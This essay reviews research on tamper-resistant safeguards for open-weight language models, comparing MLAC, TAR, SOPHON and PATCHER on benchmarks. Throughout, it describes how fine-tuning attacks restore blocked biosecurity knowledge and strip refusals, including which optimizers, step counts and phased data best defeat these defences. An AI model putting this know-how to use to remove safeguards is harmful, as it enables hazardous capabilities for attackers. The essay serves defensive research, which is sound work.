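"Self-Destructing Models" aimed to make large open models safer, but it tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a classifier with 4.4 million weights, and said that larger models would need further work. MLAC found starting weights from which BERT-tiny could not easily learn to identify gender. Anyone who hopes to use the method on a chatbot has to infer that a similar method would find starting weights from which an attacker can't easily train a large text generator to help with, say, biological weapons.

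The inference needs six premises:

1. Training can still push up the harmful loss when the model writes text instead of choosing between two labels.
2. The block holds after an attacker fine-tunes the model.
3. Protecting one desired task is enough to protect the model's general ability.
4. A short simulated attack prepares the model for longer and different real ones.
5. The attacker needs fine-tuning to teach the model the harmful ability.
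6. The developer can afford to differentiate through the whole simulated attack.

Most of the evidence comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Rishub Tamirisa, Bhrugu Bharathi and colleagues. They introduced TAR, a defence that also simulates attacks during training, and compared it with MLAC-AR and SOPHON-AR, their adaptations of MLAC and SOPHON to language models. "AR" stands for "autoregressive", meaning that the model writes text one token at a time. They tested all three methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with about 1,800 times as many weights as BERT-tiny.

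### Raising the loss over 128,000 tokens

With two labels, MLAC's calibration step kept the harmful loss from rising above 0.69, the loss from an even guess. A text generator picks each token from a much larger set, which has 128,256 entries in Llama-3. An even guess over that vocabulary has a loss of ln(128,256), or about 11.76. The loss can also go much higher. For example, it is 20.7 if the model gives the right token a probability of one in a billion.

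Calibration is hard to carry over to large language models. The two-by-two matrix would grow to 128,256 rows and columns, giving it 16 billion entries, about twice the number of weights in the model. MLAC solved for a new matrix after every simulated step. Tamirisa and colleagues describe no calibration in MLAC-AR, which simply negates the attacker's loss.

Wrong answers are also less informative in a large vocabulary. With two labels, a wrong answer reveals the right one, but a text generator can get each token wrong in 128,255 ways, and ruling out one of them barely narrows the choice. So reversing the answers can't lower the loss again, and the outer loop's push doesn't weaken as the loss grows. Deng and colleagues had encountered the same instability with image classifiers.

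This probably explains why MLAC-AR diverged under a variety of settings. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by capping the loss at 11.76, so that raising it further did not improve the outer-loop objective.

The cap did not fully solve another problem, which comes from averaging the harmful loss over the simulated attack. Suppose the attack has 64 steps and an undefended model's loss is about 2 throughout. A lasting block might hold the loss at 12 at every step, for an average of 12. But a loss of 642 at the first step and 2 at the other 63 also averages 12. Without a cap, the outer loop scores the two cases equally, and the second is much easier to produce because the attacker has hardly moved the weights by the first step. With the cap, the second case averages only about 2.2, so the objective favours the lasting block. Even so, Tamirisa and colleagues found that training with the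 capped loss hindered the simulated attacker only at the start, and the attacker quickly recovered.

One possible reason is that the attacker's fine-tuning lowers the very quantity that the defender has raised, so ordinary gradient steps are well suited to undoing the defence. TAR's outer loop therefore uses a different quantity, the entropy of the model's predictions:

$$H = -\sum_{j} p_j \ln p_j$$

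Here $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. Entropy is highest, again 11.76, when every token is equally likely. A model that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong token has a high loss but an entropy near zero, so it no longer counts as blocked. With this change, the simulated attacker eventually failed along its whole path. In one real attack, the entropy stayed close to its maximum for about the first 200 steps.

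The first premise is therefore false for the plain negated loss, but a developer can replace that loss and keep the rest of the method. MLAC-AR also differs from the original MLAC. It lacks calibration and probably second derivatives, since Tamirisa and colleagues use a first-order approximation for TAR. Its failures are thus weaker evidence against the 2023 algorithm than its name suggests.

### What survives an attack

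Tamirisa and colleagues measured blocking with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, but left out the subjects closest to the blocked one. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

They ran 26 attacks on biosecurity and 24 on each of the other subjects. Each attack fine-tuned the model for 500 steps, usually on 64 passages of text at a time.

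| Blocked subject | Model | General knowledge, before attack | Blocked subject, before attack | Blocked subject, average after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| | MLAC-AR | 49.1% | 31.2% | 50.6% |
| | SOPHON-AR | 27.2% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | No defence | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| | MLAC-AR | 47.8% | 29.9% | 33.6% |
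| | SOPHON-AR | 23.3% | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | No defence | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| | MLAC-AR | 36.0% | 26.6% | 35.1% |
| | SOPHON-AR | 24.4% | 24.6% | 30.4% |
| | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

MLAC-AR hindered the attackers. After the attacks, it scored lower in every subject than four methods that remove knowledge without simulating attacks. The most resistant of those four scored 61.3% in biosecurity, 44.3% in chemistry and 41.3% in cybersecurity.

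But this is far from the near-random result in BERT-tiny. In biosecurity, the attacks raised MLAC-AR's score from 31.2% to 50.6%, which fits the finding that the capped loss mostly affects the first few steps. The 50.6% is also an average, while the 2023 definition uses the attacker's best recipe, which must have scored at least that high. A model with random weights would presumably still score about 25%, the level of chance, after 500 steps, so that is the 2023 standard here.

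SOPHON-AR came closest to that standard in biosecurity, at 28.3%, but only because the model no longer worked: it scored 27.2% on general knowledge, barely better than guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues say that heavy tuning did not produce a usable model. The original SOPHON preserved nearly all of an image classifier's accuracy on its original task, so the failure may come from adapting the method to language models.

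Tamirisa and colleagues built both adaptations to compare with their own method, TAR, and researchers have more reason to keep tuning their own method than a rival's. Before TAR begins, a separate procedure removes the model's knowledge of the blocked subject, and TAR's training penalises changes in how the model represents other text. Tamirisa and colleagues don't mention giving MLAC-AR the same help, which might have improved its results.

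A test of TAR without its simulated attacks is better evidence for the idea behind MLAC. The biosecurity model trained without them scored 27.3% before the real attacks and 61.6% after. The model trained with them scored 28.1% before and 35.2% after. Simulating attacks barely changed the score before the real attacks but lowered the score after them by 26 points. Some of the real attacks used biology text from a collection that TAR had not trained on, a kind of test that was missing in 2023.

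So the second premise holds in part. Training against simulated fine-tuning can make a model with 8 billion weights much harder to retrain, at least for 500 steps. But with the available method most similar to MLAC, retraining restored about half of the biosecurity capability that the method had blocked.

### One desired task and general ability

MLAC needed to preserve BERT-tiny's performance on only one task, and it used one loss to do so. A chatbot has too many uses for a developer to list them all in the objective, so the developer has to train on a sample of general text and hope that the model can still do what the sample doesn't cover.

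With MLAC-AR, a lot did not survive. General knowledge fell from 67.3% to 49.1% when biosecurity was the blocked subject, and from 68.2% to 36.0% when it was cybersecurity. Subtracting the 25% that anyone gets by guessing makes it easier to compare this damage with the damage to the blocked subject. The table gives the share of the undefended model's lead over guessing that was left, for general knowledge before the attacks and for the blocked subject after them:

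| Blocked subject | MLAC-AR: general knowledge | MLAC-AR: blocked subject | TAR: general knowledge | TAR: blocked subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 57% | 56% | 70% | 22% |
| Chemistry | 53% | 38% | 73% | 9% |
| Cybersecurity | 25% | 47% | 83% | 17% |

An ideal defence would preserve all of a model's general knowledge and none of its knowledge of the blocked subject. With MLAC-AR, ordinary users lost about as much as attackers did in biosecurity, and more than attackers did in cybersecurity. There could also have been similar general damage to BERT-tiny that went unnoticed, because nobody tested the blocked model on a third task.

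TAR is much more selective. Its objective includes this term for each passage $x$ of general text:

$$L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, $h_\theta(x)$ is the numbers the model's layers compute from the passage, and $\theta_0$ is the weights before this stage of training. The second part keeps those numbers close to their old values, which protects more than preserving the answers to a single task would. Even so, TAR reduced general knowledge by 10.6 points on average. A developer can choose a milder version: with a quarter of the weight on blocking, the biosecurity model scored 62.5% on general knowledge, and attacks restored its score on the blocked subject to 39.9% instead of 35.2%.

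A different test suggests that the damage was greater than MMLU indicated. *TamperBench*, by Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, tested TAR's released model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model scored about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. In 22% of its responses, it did not give the answer letter that the prompt asked for. Accepting answers without a letter raised its score only to 24%.

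Tamirisa and colleagues checked whether people could still fine-tune the model for something harmless. After training on economics texts, the biosecurity version's score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose from 28.1% to 30.1%. That is encouraging, but they used a learning rate ten times lower than in most of their attacks and give no figure for an undefended model with the same training.

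Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when an attack failed to restore knowledge of the blocked subject, the attacked model's general knowledge was low as well. TAR therefore partly resembles SEAM, which wrecks a model that someone fine-tunes on harmful data. They consider this loss acceptable because keeping the model useful after an attack is the attacker's problem. But a biology student whose harmless dataset contains some of the blocked material could also ruin their own copy.

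### Simulated attacks and real ones

Simulating 16 attack steps during training was enough for BERT-tiny to withstand attacks of up to 1,000 steps. TAR simulates 64 steps, and its results at first look similar. In one 1,000-step attack on the biosecurity model, the harmful loss never fell below 7, while a model with ordinary unlearning lost its resistance in under 20 steps. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied the simulated attack between 8 and 64 steps, longer simulations kept the loss high for longer.

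Qi, Wei and colleagues, including Peter Henderson, found that the result at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attacker's examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced it to a software fault. A data-loading tool had not applied their random seeds, so the attacks had presented examples only in orders already used in training. After they fixed the fault, the defence still held consistently for 500 steps, but beyond that the outcome varied from run to run.

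Other researchers have since tested TAR with stronger attacks. Hossain and colleagues used *TamperBench* to run nine kinds of attack with 40 trials each, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly a model answers dangerous requests. The worst attack reached 0.88 on the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about 0.76 on TAR's released model, though part of that difference may be because a less capable model writes less convincing answers. When they trained TAR themselves, average harmfulness after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on the same Llama model, and did not fall at all on two others.

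They also tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Against this attack, tuning the settings of one version of TAR reduced harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 whatever the settings. So TAR helped when the real attack ran for no more steps than the simulated one.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives even worse results for TAR. It introduces a rival method, PATCHER, and tests both with 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 maths problems. These are the shares of harmful prompts in one benchmark, AdvBench, that the models fully complied with afterwards:

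| Model | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2% | 92.4% | 33.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 90.7% | 80.8% | 56.4% |

TAR did worse than ordinary safety training on both Qwen models. On Llama3-8B, it did better on two benchmarks but worse on a third.

The Qwen figures are as suspect as MLAC-AR's. PATCHER's developers trained those TAR models themselves, using batches of 4 examples instead of 64 and a blocking loss weight of 4.0, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues report a weight of 0.1 for this kind of safeguard. PATCHER's developers ran out of memory trying to train TAR on Llama3-8B, so they tested the officially released model, and TAR looked better there.

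Both 2026 tests also differ from the biosecurity test in that they measure whether a model keeps refusing dangerous requests. TAR was never very good at this. In its developers' own tests, attackers succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model. The 2026 results therefore don't overturn TAR's success at restricting knowledge for 500 steps, but they give little reason to expect similar success elsewhere.

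PATCHER's results suggest that the length of the simulated attack matters. The method simulates 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning, records the total change in the weights, and then trains the model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers even with that change added. It repeats this 15 times. The defence was weak with only 50 simulated steps, improved quickly as the number rose to 300, and improved less beyond that.

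The researchers offer a mathematical reason. Like TAR, PATCHER updates the weights without second derivatives. Let $\sigma$ be the error in that update, as a fraction of the size of the ideal update for the real attack. For a small learning rate $\eta$,

$$\sigma \le \eta\Big(M_-\,T_{\text{real}} + M_+\,G\,\big(T_{\text{real}} - T_{\text{sim}}\big)\Big) + \text{terms of order } \eta^2$$

$T_{\text{real}}$ and $T_{\text{sim}}$ are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks. $M_-$ and $M_+$ are limits on the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and $G$ is a limit on the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. The second part disappears when the simulated attack is as long as the real one, but the first part does not depend on $T_{\text{sim}}$, so a longer simulation cannot remove it.

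The formula can't fully explain the improvement. Going from 50 to 300 simulated steps greatly improved the defence, but it shortened the gap to a 2,000-step attack by only 13%, from 1,950 steps to 1,700. The formula also gives only an upper limit, and it assumes that the real attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulated one.

Real attackers can choose otherwise, and the kind of attack matters as well as its length. Attacks on PATCHER got harmful answers 4.0% of the time with the Muon optimizer and 44.9% of the time with RMSProp. An attack that combined a phase of harmless text with a phase of biology text broke an early version of TAR. Adding a 64-step simulation of that attack to training cut the model's biosecurity score after the attack from 58.7% to 29.7%, even though the real attack lasted 500 steps. A short simulation can therefore defend against a longer attack of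 a kind the developer anticipated, but attackers can keep looking for other kinds after the model is released.

### Teaching an ability or unlocking one

BERT-tiny could not classify people by gender when the researchers released it to their simulated attacker. The attacker had to add a new classification head and train it on the two labels, so making that training fail was enough to block the task. MLAC's objective reflects this, because it measures performance on the harmful task only after at least one step of fine-tuning.

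A chatbot may already have harmful knowledge before anyone fine-tunes it. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly without any fine-tuning, because it had picked up the knowledge in pretraining. Fine-tuning such a model is often just a way to remove its refusals. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that people can often get harmful answers from models protected by TAR or SEAM without fine-tuning them.

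For a task like this, the developer has to remove the knowledge first and then stop people from restoring it. TAR therefore begins with a separate procedure that trains the model to turn text about the blocked subject into random noise inside its layers. When Tamirisa and colleagues skipped that procedure, the finished model scored 47.3% on biosecurity before any attack and 35.5% on average after the attacks, most of which lowered its score.

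Removing knowledge from a finished model is difficult, and an attempt may only hide much of it. The attacks raised MLAC-AR's biosecurity score by 19 points. Some of that gain could be new learning, since many of the attacks trained on biology text, but a model that had lost its expert knowledge would probably need far more than 500 steps to regain it. A developer who controls pretraining can avoid this problem by leaving the material out of the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*.

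The fifth premise still holds for some harmful tasks. A government that wants a model to recognise its dissidents has to supply examples, because no pretrained model contains the information needed to identify them. The BERT-tiny experiment is a reasonable small-scale model of that attack, but a poor model of an attack meant to make a chatbot explain something already in its training data.

### The cost of differentiating through an attack

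MLAC's meta-gradient passes through every simulated step, and Mitchell and colleagues chose BERT-tiny to save computation. For Llama-3-8B, Tamirisa and colleagues used the first-order shortcut instead, and they still needed eight 80-gigabyte graphics cards and further savings. They scored only some of the points along each simulated attack, for example every fourth step, and added up the gradients one at a time to save memory. They ran 750 outer steps for each blocked subject, compared with 50,000 for BERT-tiny. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports that TAR took 2.5 times as long as ordinary safety training and used twice the memory, while PATCHER took 2.25 times as long and used about a quarter more memory, because it reuses each simulated attack for many updates. The sixth premise therefore looks doubtful for MLAC as originally written,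 but TAR's biosecurity result suggests that a developer can get much of the benefit without the full meta-gradient.
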